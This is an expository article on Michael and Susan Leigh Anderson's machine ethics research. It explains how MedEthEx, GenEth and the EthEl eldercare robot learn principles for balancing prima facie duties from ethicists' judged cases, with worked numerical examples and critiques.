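# Michael Anderson's work on machine ethics: learning ethical principles from ethicists and building them into machines

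## Michael Anderson's career and his case for machines that reason about ethics

Michael Anderson is a computer scientist at the University of Hartford who helped found machine ethics with the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. The field studies how to build machines that treat people acceptably because they work out what they ought to do, whereas the older field of computer ethics concerns the conduct of people who use machines. The Andersons start from dilemmas on which ethicists agree, use a learning program to extract a general principle from them, and then use that principle to determine what a machine does.

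Anderson earned his doctorate in computer science and engineering at the University of Connecticut and is now professor emeritus at Hartford, according to the biographical note *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson*. His earlier research was on reasoning with diagrams, and he co-chaired Diagrams 2000, a conference on the subject. Researchers in that field wanted programs to draw conclusions directly from a diagram, as a person reads a route off a map, whereas most programs first turn the picture into sentences or formulas.

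Susan Leigh Anderson holds a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, and is professor emerita of philosophy at the University of Connecticut, where she specialised in applied ethics. Some ethical theories contain several duties but no rule for deciding what to do when they conflict. She came to the partnership hoping that computers might help to find such a rule, as Anderson and Anderson explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*.

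### Founding the field

The writer and computer scientist J. Storrs Hall introduced the phrase "machine ethics" in 2000. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson recalled that most people at the turn of the century took the idea for science fiction. The Andersons therefore began with the modest aims of showing that a machine's behaviour can raise ethical concerns even if it is not fully autonomous, that a program can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does.

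Their first paper, written with Chris Armen of Amherst College for a 2004 workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposed programming ethical principles into machines. Jeremy, a program that computes a utilitarian sum, dates from that workshop, according to the project's website, Machine Ethics. In 2005 the three organised the AAAI Fall Symposium on machine ethics, the first international symposium on the subject. It brought together philosophers and computer scientists with very different proposals. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted to mine the web for what people in general find acceptable, while Marcello Guarini trained neural networks on example cases.

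A special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006. It included the philosopher James Moor's account of the ways a machine can be an ethical agent. It also included *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), in which Anderson, Anderson and Armen described the learning method and its first product, the medical adviser MedEthEx. An invited article in *AI Magazine* in 2007 made the general case for the field. Anderson and Anderson introduced the work to a wider public in *Scientific American* with *Robot Be Good* (2010), which presented a Nao robot as the first to act on an ethical principle.

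*Machine Ethics*, published by Cambridge University Press in 2011, collected the field's early work. Its five parts cover the nature of machine ethics, its importance, the issues it raises, approaches to building ethical machines, and visions of its future. In the introduction, Anderson and Anderson list contributors including the philosophers Moor and Luciano Floridi, the sociologist Sherry Turkle, and the AI researchers Drew McDermott and Selmer Bringsjord. The editors also included three contributors who were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all: Helen Seville, Deborah Field, and Bruce McLaren, who built programs that retrieve relevant cases for human decision-makers. The website lists later projects up to 2022, including the principle-learning program GenEth and work with Edmond Awad on public opinion in policy decisions.

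### Why a machine should hold its own principles

The 2007 article offered three reasons for the field. First, machines already act in ways that can harm people, and they will do so more as they gain autonomy. Second, public fear of badly behaved machines could stop the development of autonomous systems, so the future of AI may depend on credible safeguards. Third, programming an ethical theory exposes gaps that ethicists overlook, because a programmer cannot leave the theory vague. The Andersons like to quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes philosophy honest" when they make this point.

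Anderson and Anderson illustrate the claim about harm with a deliberately ordinary example, a demonstration video of a small household robot that does little more than set and deliver reminders. The robot asks an elderly woman whether she has taken her medication, makes her show it the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video indicates that the woman knows. The robot promises to remind her when her favourite programme is on. When she has guests and sends it away, it answers, "You don't love me anymore." Even a machine this simple raises issues of autonomy, privacy, promise-keeping and the false suggestion of affection.

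These reasons show that some kind of safeguard is needed, but not that the machine must do the ethical reasoning, since a careful designer might do all of it in advance. Moor distinguishes three kinds of ethical agent. An implicit ethical agent, such as an autopilot or a cash machine that cannot cheat the customer, behaves well because its designer made it do so. An explicit ethical agent, the kind the Andersons aim to build, represents the situation, its possible actions and some ethical theory, and calculates the best action from them, much as a chess program calculates a move. A full ethical agent, such as an adult human, goes beyond both in having consciousness, intentions and free will.

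Part of their argument is that an eldercare robot will meet combinations of requests, needs and refusals that its designers did not foresee. By contrast, a designer can foresee nearly everything that a cash machine might do and build in safeguards. Anderson and Anderson object to forbidding the robot every action that might raise an ethical question, because that would prevent much of the good it could do. A general principle gives the robot something to apply in unforeseen cases. In her paper for the 2005 symposium, Susan Leigh Anderson credits Michael Anderson with a practical test, by which a machine reasons about ethics itself if it can reach a judgment in a dilemma that nobody has presented to it before.

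The Andersons give more weight to the other part, which is about justification. Suppose two residents of a care home want the television remote, and the robot hands it to one of them. The other is annoyed until the robot reminds her that she watched her favourite programme the day before. A machine without a principle might have made the same choice, but it could not have given the reason. The Andersons compare this with Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely happening to act in agreement with it. They argue that people will not trust machines in their homes and hospitals unless the machines can defend what they do in terms people find reasonable.

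A machine's justification earns trust only if the principle it cites is the one that produced its choice. A program that chose by one process and composed a plausible reason by another would satisfy the listener but still lack what the Andersons want. The same concern lies behind Michael Anderson's doubts about deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, he said that such systems are black boxes built from unvetted data, and that he could not see how anyone would guarantee that they behave ethically. Some researchers think the line between implicit and explicit agents is less sharp than Moor drew it, and place trained neural networks somewhere between the two.

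*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, by Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, finds good initial reasons for pursuing machine ethics but also identifies risks that its practitioners must manage. The Andersons addressed the fear that a machine might start out ethical and later turn to its own advantage. They replied in 2007 that human selfishness may be an inheritance from evolutionary competition, which a designed machine need not share. Even without that inheritance, a machine could behave selfishly for other reasons, such as a badly chosen goal.

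### Acting rightly and being responsible

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of an ethical machine at all. They hold that a moral agent must have free will and must act intentionally, which requires consciousness, and that machines have neither free will nor consciousness. Steve Torrance goes further and argues that only organic beings are genuinely sentient, and that only sentient beings can be subjects of moral appraisal.

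The Andersons answer that judging an action right is separate from holding someone morally responsible for it, though the two usually go together in human beings. Holding someone responsible requires supposing that they intended the action and could in some sense have done otherwise, while judging the action right requires only comparing it with the alternatives. A machine can therefore perform the right action, and cite an acceptable principle for it, without deserving praise or blame. The Andersons also argue that although a human being needs empathy to notice suffering, a machine might detect suffering and include it in its calculations without feeling anything. They add that strong emotion often leads people to behave badly.

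The reply succeeds against the charge of conceptual confusion, because the Andersons never claimed to build full ethical agents. But if the machine cannot bear the blame for a harmful choice, somebody else must. Susan Leigh Anderson accepts that people will have to answer for what driverless cars do, because people gave the cars their rules.

In 2005 she also argued that a machine which guides its own behaviour by an ethical theory must know whether to count its own interests. This was one of her reasons for building ethical advisers before autonomous machines, since an adviser on how people should treat other people doesn't have to answer that question. By 2021 she no longer thought that a machine had to settle its own moral status to decide how to treat others. Michael Anderson made a compatible point about the duty of self-maintenance in their robots. A robot recharges so that it can keep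 serving its user, and the duty implies nothing about the robot's moral standing.

### Why not Asimov's laws?

Many people assume that Isaac Asimov's stories supplied the principles a machine needs to reason about ethics. Under his Three Laws of Robotics, a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

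In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, Susan Leigh Anderson rejects the three laws, using Asimov's own story "The Bicentennial Man". In the story, bullies meet the robot Andrew on his way to the library and order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The law of obedience outranks the law of self-preservation, so he must comply, and he cannot resist without risking injury to the bullies. He survives only because a human friend arrives.

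Her argument from this scene considers two cases. In the first, a robot like Andrew has moral standing, meaning that others must take its interests into account. She reviews criteria that philosophers have proposed for moral standing, among them the capacity to suffer (Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer), self-consciousness (Kant) and the capacity to desire what one claims a right to (Michael Tooley). She concludes that Andrew meets most if not all of them, so laws that make him a slave are immoral. She concedes that it would be very hard to establish any of these traits in a real robot, because a sceptic can always reply that someone programmed it to talk that way.

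For the case where the robot has no moral standing, she borrows Kant's argument about animals. Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too. By the same reasoning, laws that let people abuse a humanlike robot would endanger human beings. In the story, the bullies do go on to insult Andrew's rescuer.

The Kantian part of the argument depends on the psychological claim that cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people, and a scene in a story is not evidence for that claim. Susan Anderson says the argument grows stronger the more a machine resembles a human being, which makes it weak for an automatic pill dispenser. She repeated her case against the laws in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, a chapter in the 2011 volume.

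Another objection to Asimov's laws applies to any machine, humanlike or not. The laws form a fixed ranking in which the higher law always wins. Michael Anderson credits Asimov with a landmark in thinking about robots, but in the 2021 interview he criticizes this rigid ranking. He also complains that the laws are loosely specified, demand slavish obedience and leave out duties. They contain nothing about fairness or promises, for example. His test case is the robot's need to maintain itself, which should come first when nothing else is pressing but give way when the user faces great harm, so no fixed rank suits it.

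### From Bentham's sum to Ross's duties

The Andersons looked for a replacement among theories of right action. They thought virtue ethics, which concerns what sort of person to be, was unsuitable because they cared only about what machines do. Anderson and colleagues set four requirements for an acceptable theory. It must be consistent, never making one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances, and complete, covering every dilemma. People must be able to follow it in practice, and its verdicts must agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

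They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, because Bentham had described it as "moral arithmetic" and it was plainly computable. The right action, on this theory, is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone affected counting equally. For each action one computes

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

where the sum runs over all the people affected, and intensity goes from −2 (very displeasurable) to 2 (very pleasurable).

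This example uses an everyday dilemma from Anderson and Anderson, with invented numbers. You have promised your elderly parents to clear their overflowing gutters today, and three days of rain are coming. As you leave, a friend calls. Her car has broken down, she needs a lift, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour.

| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
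| Clear the gutters | Mother | +1 | 3 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| | Father | +1 | 3 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| | Friend | −2 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| | **Total** | | | | **+3.2** |
| Fetch the friend | Mother | −1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| | Father | −1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| | Friend | +2 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| | **Total** | | | | **−1.4** |

The gutters score higher. The version of Jeremy that Anderson and colleagues describe in 2006 took simpler inputs. The user chose one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood, which the program converted to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program then multiplied the two, with no separate figure for duration. On those inputs the gutters score 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0 and the friend scores −0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 0.6, so the friend now scores higher. The arithmetic is trivial for a machine, and the answer depends heavily on what the user has to enter.

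The Andersons thought that, given good inputs, a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person. It would calculate instead of guessing, it would not favour itself or its friends, and it could consider every available action. But they thought the theory itself met only the first three requirements and failed the fourth. It can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists regard as a violation of the victim's rights. It also conflicts with justice, because what people deserve depends on what they did in the past, while the sum counts only future pleasure. In the gutters example, likewise, the promise to the parents and the debt to the friend enter the table only insofar as somebody will feel better or worse because of them.

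A convinced utilitarian can answer that this begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether such intuitions should count against a theory at all. Under the Andersons' fourth requirement they do count, so anyone who rejects that requirement has little reason to accept the rest of the Andersons' argument.

Their next program, W.D., was a response to these criticisms. It bears the initials of W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who held in 1930 that no single absolute duty exists. As the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes it, W.D. follows several of Ross's prima facie duties in place of one. A prima facie duty binds unless a stronger duty overrides it on a particular occasion. Ross suggested seven, and allowed that the list could change:

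- fidelity, or keeping one's promises
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude, or returning favours
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing the most good
- nonmaleficence, or doing the least harm
- self-improvement.

Anderson and colleagues value the list because it keeps the best parts of rival theories. Fidelity, reparation, gratitude and justice are Kantian in spirit. Beneficence and nonmaleficence divide the utilitarian principle in two, so that avoiding harm can weigh more than doing good. This accounts for the intuition against killing one person to save five. A duty-based theory can also vary by field, so medicine and journalism can have different lists, and ethicists can add a duty when a case shows that they need one. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) later used this flexibility by deriving the duties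 themselves from dialogue with ethicists.

Ross's theory includes all the relevant considerations in the gutters example. Fidelity and beneficence favour the parents, while gratitude and beneficence favour the friend. But the theory doesn't determine which action is right. Ross advised using intuition, which a machine does not have. Anderson and Anderson argue that intuition also serves people poorly, because they may have no intuition about a case, or conflicting ones, and tend to stress whichever duty excuses what they already wanted to do. Without a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, Ross's theory meets the four requirements less well than Bentham's. It is inconsistent because one duty can make an action right while another makes it wrong. It is incomplete and impractical because it leaves the agent without an answer, and it lets people rationalise choices that ethicists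 would condemn.

A fixed ranking of the duties would bring back the fault in Asimov's laws. Anderson and colleagues found that fixed numerical weights, which look more promising, are too crude to express how duties relate. With one weight per duty, a unit of broken promise would always count as much as the same amount of harm, however grave the harm became. The Andersons instead used a procedure from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed generalising from confident judgments about particular cases, testing the result on further cases and revising it where it fails. They had a machine-learning program do the generalising.

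## Learning an ethical principle from ethicists' judgments

The Andersons and Armen first tried this with MedEthEx (2006), a program that advises on one type of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The health worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Trying again may intrude on the patient's own choice, but accepting the refusal may let the patient suffer from a decision based on fear or false information.

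The duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who list respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. Only the first three bear on this dilemma. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because four duties are easier to handle than Ross's seven and because biomedical ethicists agree about particular cases more often than ethicists in other fields. They took the correct verdicts from a discussion of similar cases by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from their team's ethicist.

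### Turning a dilemma into numbers

Each action receives a value from −2 to +2 for each duty. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the health worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence works the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. Autonomy takes only three values here: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. For a refusal to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the illness and the likely results of refusing treatment, and must be free enough of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

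In the first two training cases in the conference paper on MedEthEx, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. One patient refuses because of an irrational fear of medication, and the other because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid it. Ethicists would try again to change the first patient's mind but accept the second patient's decision.

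| Case | Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | Try again (preferable) | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| | Accept | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| | **Differential** | **+4** | **+4** | **−2** |
| Religious belief | Accept (preferable) | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| | **Differential** | **−4** | **−4** | **+3** |

The differential is the preferable action's value minus the other action's. Reversing the subtraction produces a negative case, an example of a preference that the program must not accept. The negative of the irrational-fear case is therefore (−4, −4, +2).

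### Narrowing the rule

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. The program must define a relation, supersedes(A1, A2), that is true when action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. The definition must be complete, covering every positive case, and consistent, covering no negative case. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* describes the same relation as central to the Andersons' later systems, EthEl and GenEth.

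The program starts with a rule so general that every action supersedes every other. The rule sets a lower bound on each differential, initially −4, the lowest possible value. The program then raises these bounds until the rule excludes the negative cases. If this also excludes a positive case, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

The two cases above can be worked by hand. After the irrational-fear case, raising the lower bound on the nonmaleficence differential to −3 is enough, because the positive case (+4) still passes and the negative case (−4) fails. But this rule gives the wrong result in the religious case, where accepting the refusal (−4) fails and trying again (+4) passes. Also requiring an autonomy differential of at least −2 rules out trying again, which scores −3 on autonomy. A new clause, satisfied whenever the autonomy differential is at least 3, allows accepting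 the refusal.

In a case the program has not seen, a patient with the same kind of religious belief refuses an antibiotic that would prevent only minor complications. Anderson and Anderson give accepting the refusal the values −1, −1 and +2, and trying again +1, +1 and −1, so the differential for accepting is (−2, −2, +3). The new clause applies, so the rule recommends accepting. The differential for trying again has an autonomy value of −3, which no clause allows.

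Two cases are not enough, however. Suppose a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The differential for trying again to change his mind is (+2, +2, −2), and for accepting his refusal it is (−2, −2, +2). The rule learned from two cases endorses both actions. Ethicists would try again, and adding this case forces the program to raise the bound on nonmaleficence.

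Two further cases separate greater benefits from smaller ones. One patient has heard false rumours about a medicine that could only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, and the health worker should accept his refusal. Another refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large facial growth that has damaged his career and social life. His doctor believes that depression explains the refusal, and should try again. From the religious, rumour, chemotherapy and facial-growth cases, Anderson and colleagues obtained four clauses, any one of which makes the first action preferable:

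| Clause | Nonmaleficence differential | Beneficence differential | Autonomy differential | Cases it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 | 9 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | 2 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 | 6 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 | 1 |

Under the learned principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

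The last column adds up to 18, the number of possible cases. The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit has the same three levels, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 combinations. According to the Andersons' 2007 article, the program learned from four of these cases and answered the other fourteen correctly. The 2006 conference paper uses five training cases because it includes the irrational-fear case. The rule learned from four cases also answers that case correctly, through clause 3. Eight of the fourteen unseen cases are fully autonomous refusals, all of which clause 1 settles, so the unseen cases are less varied than they might seem.

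Clause 2 also covers cases well below the one that produced it. Anderson and colleagues call this region somewhat speculative, since the program applies the clause there until a counterexample appears, and then narrows it. They compare this with reflective equilibrium, the procedure they took from Rawls. The program carries out only half of that procedure, because it changes the rule but never a verdict, while in Rawls's method a convincing principle can also lead people to give up a judgment.

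MedEthEx asks a health worker a chain of questions about each duty, converts the answers into duty values, applies the rule and justifies its recommendation. The health worker therefore makes much of the ethical judgment when answering the questions. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, ask whether the religious patient is really free of outside pressure, for example from a religious leader. If he is not, accepting his refusal rates +1 for autonomy instead of +2. His case then has the same values as the irrational-fear case, and the recommendation reverses.

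### Why fixed weights fail

The training cases show why the Andersons rejected fixed weights. With fixed weights, a program would multiply each differential by its duty's weight and choose the action with the higher total. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy.

- The chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0, so *n* + *b* > *a*.
- The religious case requires −4*n* − 4*b* + 3*a* > 0, so 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*).

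If *a* is smaller than *n* + *b*, then 3*a* is smaller than 3(*n* + *b*), so with non-negative weights 3*a* cannot exceed 4(*n* + *b*). Allowing negative weights does not remove the contradiction. The rumour case requires *a* > *b* and the facial-growth case requires 2*b* > *a*, so *a* and *b* must both be positive. Since *n* + *b* must exceed *a*, it is positive too, and 3*a* still cannot exceed 4(*n* + *b*).

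Pontier and Hoorn ran into the problem when they built a program that adds up weighted duties. They used weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for nonmaleficence and 0.52 for beneficence, and halved the duty values so that they ran from −1 to 1. The program matched the ethicists on five of six medical cases. In the sixth, the case of the religious patient with the deadly infection, accepting scored 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26 and trying again scored −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76, so the program favored trying again, unlike the ethicists. To correct this, Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives two extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy.

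The impossibility also depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal counted +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. But the 6 would implicitly encode a rule that full autonomy always takes priority. The learned clauses make that rule explicit, so an ethicist can examine it.

### GenEth: learning the duties as well

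MedEthEx began with three duties and a fixed scale. Anderson and Anderson (2014) removed both assumptions in GenEth, a general ethical dilemma analyser that works out the duties and the scale in a dialogue with an ethicist. They published a longer account in 2018.

The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and then enters cases, stating which action is preferable and which ethically relevant features each action has, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number gives the degree to which a feature is present or absent. If a feature is present in the preferable action, or absent from the other one, GenEth infers a duty to maximise it, and in the opposite situation a duty to minimise it. GenEth then represents each action as a list of duty values, and each case as a list of the differences between the two actions' values.

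A principle has the same form as the MedEthEx rule. For actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ and duties 1 to *n*, it is

*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ← (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ),

where Δ*d* is a differential, each *v* is a lower bound, and each bracket is one of *m* clauses. Probability and time do not appear in it. Anderson and Anderson regard them as matters that affect the value of a feature, and leave it to other parts of a machine to estimate them.

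Contradictions reveal the need for new features and finer scales. If two cases have identical values but ethicists correctly give them opposite verdicts, the description must have left something out. For example, a scale that recorded only whether an action respects or violates autonomy would not distinguish the two patients with the deadly infection, although ethicists would try again with one and accept the other's decision. A finer scale separates a fully autonomous refusal from one that is less than fully autonomous. Other pairs need a new feature. A driver racing to a hospital and a driver speeding for fun may be equally far over the limit, and only the harm to the passenger distinguishes them.

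Pontier and Hoorn raise a harder case, a patient's fully autonomous request for euthanasia. It would have the same values as the religious refusal, yet many countries forbid active euthanasia. A legal ban does not settle the ethical question, but if ethicists judged the two cases differently, MedEthEx could not represent the difference. GenEth would require the ethicist to identify it, perhaps as the distinction between killing and allowing to die.

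### An example from assisted driving

Anderson and Anderson illustrate GenEth with a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. The relevant duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The table lists the differentials in favour of the preferable action.

| Case | Preferable action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
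|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane on a clear road | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
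| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

From the first case alone, GenEth learns a single condition, that the autonomy differential must be at least −1. The weaving driver does not satisfy it, so the program adds a clause in favour of staying in lane. The hospital case introduces two new duties, concerning speed and harm, but the existing clauses already give the right answer. The bale of hay needs a wider scale for collisions and harm, and produces a third clause. After all six cases the principle has five clauses, and one action is preferable to another if at least one of them holds:

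1. The lane differential is at least 1.
2. The collision differential is at least 1.
3. The harm-prevention differential is at least 1.
4. The speed-limit differential is at least 1, and the harm-prevention differential is at least −1.
5. The lane, autonomy, speed-limit and harm-prevention differentials are all at least −1.

The fourth clause deals with speeding. Taking control from the reckless driver has the differentials (0, 0, −2, +4, 0). The speed-limit value of 4 is above 1 and the harm value of 0 is above −1, so the car should intervene. Taking control from the driver on the way to hospital has the differentials (0, 0, −2, +2, −2). The harm value of −2 is too low for the fourth clause, and no other clause applies. When the comparison is reversed, leaving the driver in control satisfies the third clause because it helps to prevent harm.

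Anderson and Anderson assign case 1 to the fourth clause and case 5 to the fifth, but these assignments are reversed. Case 1 has a speed-limit differential of 0, which fails the fourth clause, and case 5 has an autonomy differential of −2, which fails the fifth. The mistake does not affect the principle, but it could lead a machine to cite the wrong precedent. The Andersons want each clause to be traceable to the cases that produced it, so that a machine can support its choice by citing a similar case. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, an outside account, likewise describes GenEth's explanations (2018) as comparing two options feature by feature and then appealing to the principle.

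The principle also has gaps, as Anderson and Anderson acknowledge. It is complete and consistent on the training cases, but it can contradict itself on others. Suppose a driver swerves out of lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would mean steering back. With values like those in the table, taking control might give (0, +2, −2, 0, −2). Under the first clause, taking control is preferable because it keeps the car in lane. Under the third, leaving the driver in control is preferable because that prevents harm, so each action is preferable to the other. If an ethicist entered this case with the verdict that the driver should keep control, GenEth could repair the first clause by adding a lower bound on harm.

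The Andersons kept inductive logic programming instead of a statistical method partly because it can work with a handful of cases, and cases on which ethicists agree are scarce. Support vector machines, a statistical method that separates examples into classes, can also represent relationships that fixed weights cannot, but they provide very little explanation for their answers. The Andersons also tried decision trees, which sort examples through a series of questions. For the driving cases, the rules extracted from the trees were harder to read and covered fewer cases outside the training set.

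### Between top-down and bottom-up

Researchers in machine ethics distinguish top-down methods, which apply an ethical theory, from bottom-up methods, which learn from examples. The Andersons' method combines them. MedEthEx takes its duties from a theory and learns from cases how to balance them. GenEth is more bottom-up because it learns the duties from cases too, but it still assumes, following Ross, that the right action depends on how far each alternative satisfies or violates a set of duties.

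Guarini's neural network is closer to a purely bottom-up system. He trained it to classify acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, given their motives and consequences, and it gave plausible answers to new cases. But it had no principle to cite or revise, and Guarini concluded that learning from cases was not enough. People seem to need principles when they reconsider a verdict or look for a morally relevant difference between similar cases.

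McLaren's programs use cases but leave the judgment to people. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about telling the truth and lists the reasons that apply to both, to only one, or more strongly to one. SIROCCO retrieves past cases and professional codes relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics. McLaren did not have the programs make decisions because he thought ethical problems were too ill-defined for a program to decide. The Andersons reply that a problem may be well enough defined within a narrow field, and the 18 medical cases support this for a very narrow field.

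Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen also favour combining the two directions, but, as Pontier and Hoorn report, they consider MedEthEx too rudimentary for the complexity of human decision-making. They want a system that also gathers information through its senses, interprets its situation and predicts what its actions will do. The criticism is fair if the aim is to model human moral thought, but the Andersons aim only to find the right action once a person or another part of the machine has done the difficult work of describing the situation.

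### Does the method advance ethical theory?

The Andersons claim that a machine can help to discover ethical principles as well as follow them. Their main evidence is the MedEthEx rule. They believe nobody had stated it explicitly before, although they grant that it was clearly implicit in the ethicists' verdicts. These claims are compatible, since a grammarian can be the first to write down a rule that every speaker already follows. But the discovery is modest, because the team had already decided to record whether a refusal was fully autonomous and whether a harm or lost benefit was severe, and the rule consists of those same distinctions. An ethicist with all 18 verdicts in a table could probably have found it by hand.

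The Andersons also think the rule supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to help, since any violation of nonmaleficence justifies a challenge but only a severe violation of beneficence does. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson added that the result lends credence to reflective equilibrium. The rule shows that the experts' verdicts fit Ross's view, but it is weaker evidence that Ross was right, because the experts may already have shared his view.

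Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that the method cannot produce the breakthroughs the Andersons hope for. A breakthrough would resolve a dilemma that divides ethicists, but the program needs their agreement before it can learn anything. The Andersons answer that describing a disputed case by its features and their intensities may settle the dispute, and will otherwise show exactly where the ethicists disagree. Two ethicists might be considering different features, judging the same feature to be present to different degrees, or balancing the same duties differently. Giving ethicists a way to examine their disagreements is a more plausible contribution to ethics than the MedEthEx rule, though they still have to resolve those disagreements themselves.

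## Putting the principle in charge of an eldercare robot

EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare", was the Andersons' first system to act on a learned principle; MedEthEx had only given advice. It reminds a patient to take medication and, if the patient refuses, decides whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons reused the MedEthEx rule instead of training EthEl on new cases, because the same three duties apply and notifying the overseer corresponds to trying again to change the patient's mind.

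### Deciding when to interrupt

For each medication, the doctor enters five facts:

- the time at which the patient should take it
- the greatest harm that could follow from missing it (none, some or considerable)
- the number of hours until the harm reaches that level
- the greatest benefit the patient could expect from it
- the number of hours until the patient loses that benefit.

EthEl uses these to work out how the duty values change with time. While the patient goes without the medication, the values for reminding rise and the values for not reminding fall. EthEl reminds the patient when the principle ranks reminding above not reminding. If the patient ignores the reminder, EthEl compares notifying the overseer with not notifying in the same way.

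Suppose, using invented numbers, that missing a dose would cause considerable harm (2) after four hours, and that the values change by one every two hours. Reminding scores −1 for autonomy and not reminding scores +1. When the dose falls due, the differential for reminding is (0, 0, −2), in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, which satisfies no clause of the rule. Two hours later, reminding scores +1 for nonmaleficence and not reminding scores −1, so the differential is (+2, 0, −2). This satisfies clause 3, and EthEl gives the reminder. If the medication offered only a considerable benefit, the differential after two hours would be (0, +2, −2), which satisfies no clause. EthEl would wait the full four hours, until the differential reached (0, +4, −2) and satisfied clause 4.

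*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a utilitarian critique of the Andersons' work, describes the decision as adding up each action's values and choosing the action with the higher total. In its example, reminding goes from (0, 0, −1) to (2, 2, −1) and not reminding starts at (0, 0, 2), so reminding ends with the higher total, 3 against 2. EthEl does not add the values up. The autonomy differential is −3, which no clause of the MedEthEx rule accepts, however great the harm, so with those values EthEl would never issue a reminder.

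Under MedEthEx's principle, health workers should accept a fully autonomous refusal, represented by an autonomy differential of −3. EthEl cannot identify such a refusal because none of its five inputs concerns the patient's reasons. Anderson and Anderson left out the exception for these refusals when they stated the principle for their robot in 2010. The robot could therefore report a religious patient whose refusal health workers should accept under MedEthEx's principle. Reporting a refusal is less serious than overriding it, since the overseer can still ask about the patient's reasons.

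### The Nao demonstration

According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, in 2010 the Andersons programmed the principle into Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find the patient, walk over, bring the medication, hold a spoken exchange and e-mail the overseer. The learning took place while the Andersons were designing the software, so the robot applied the principle without revising it.

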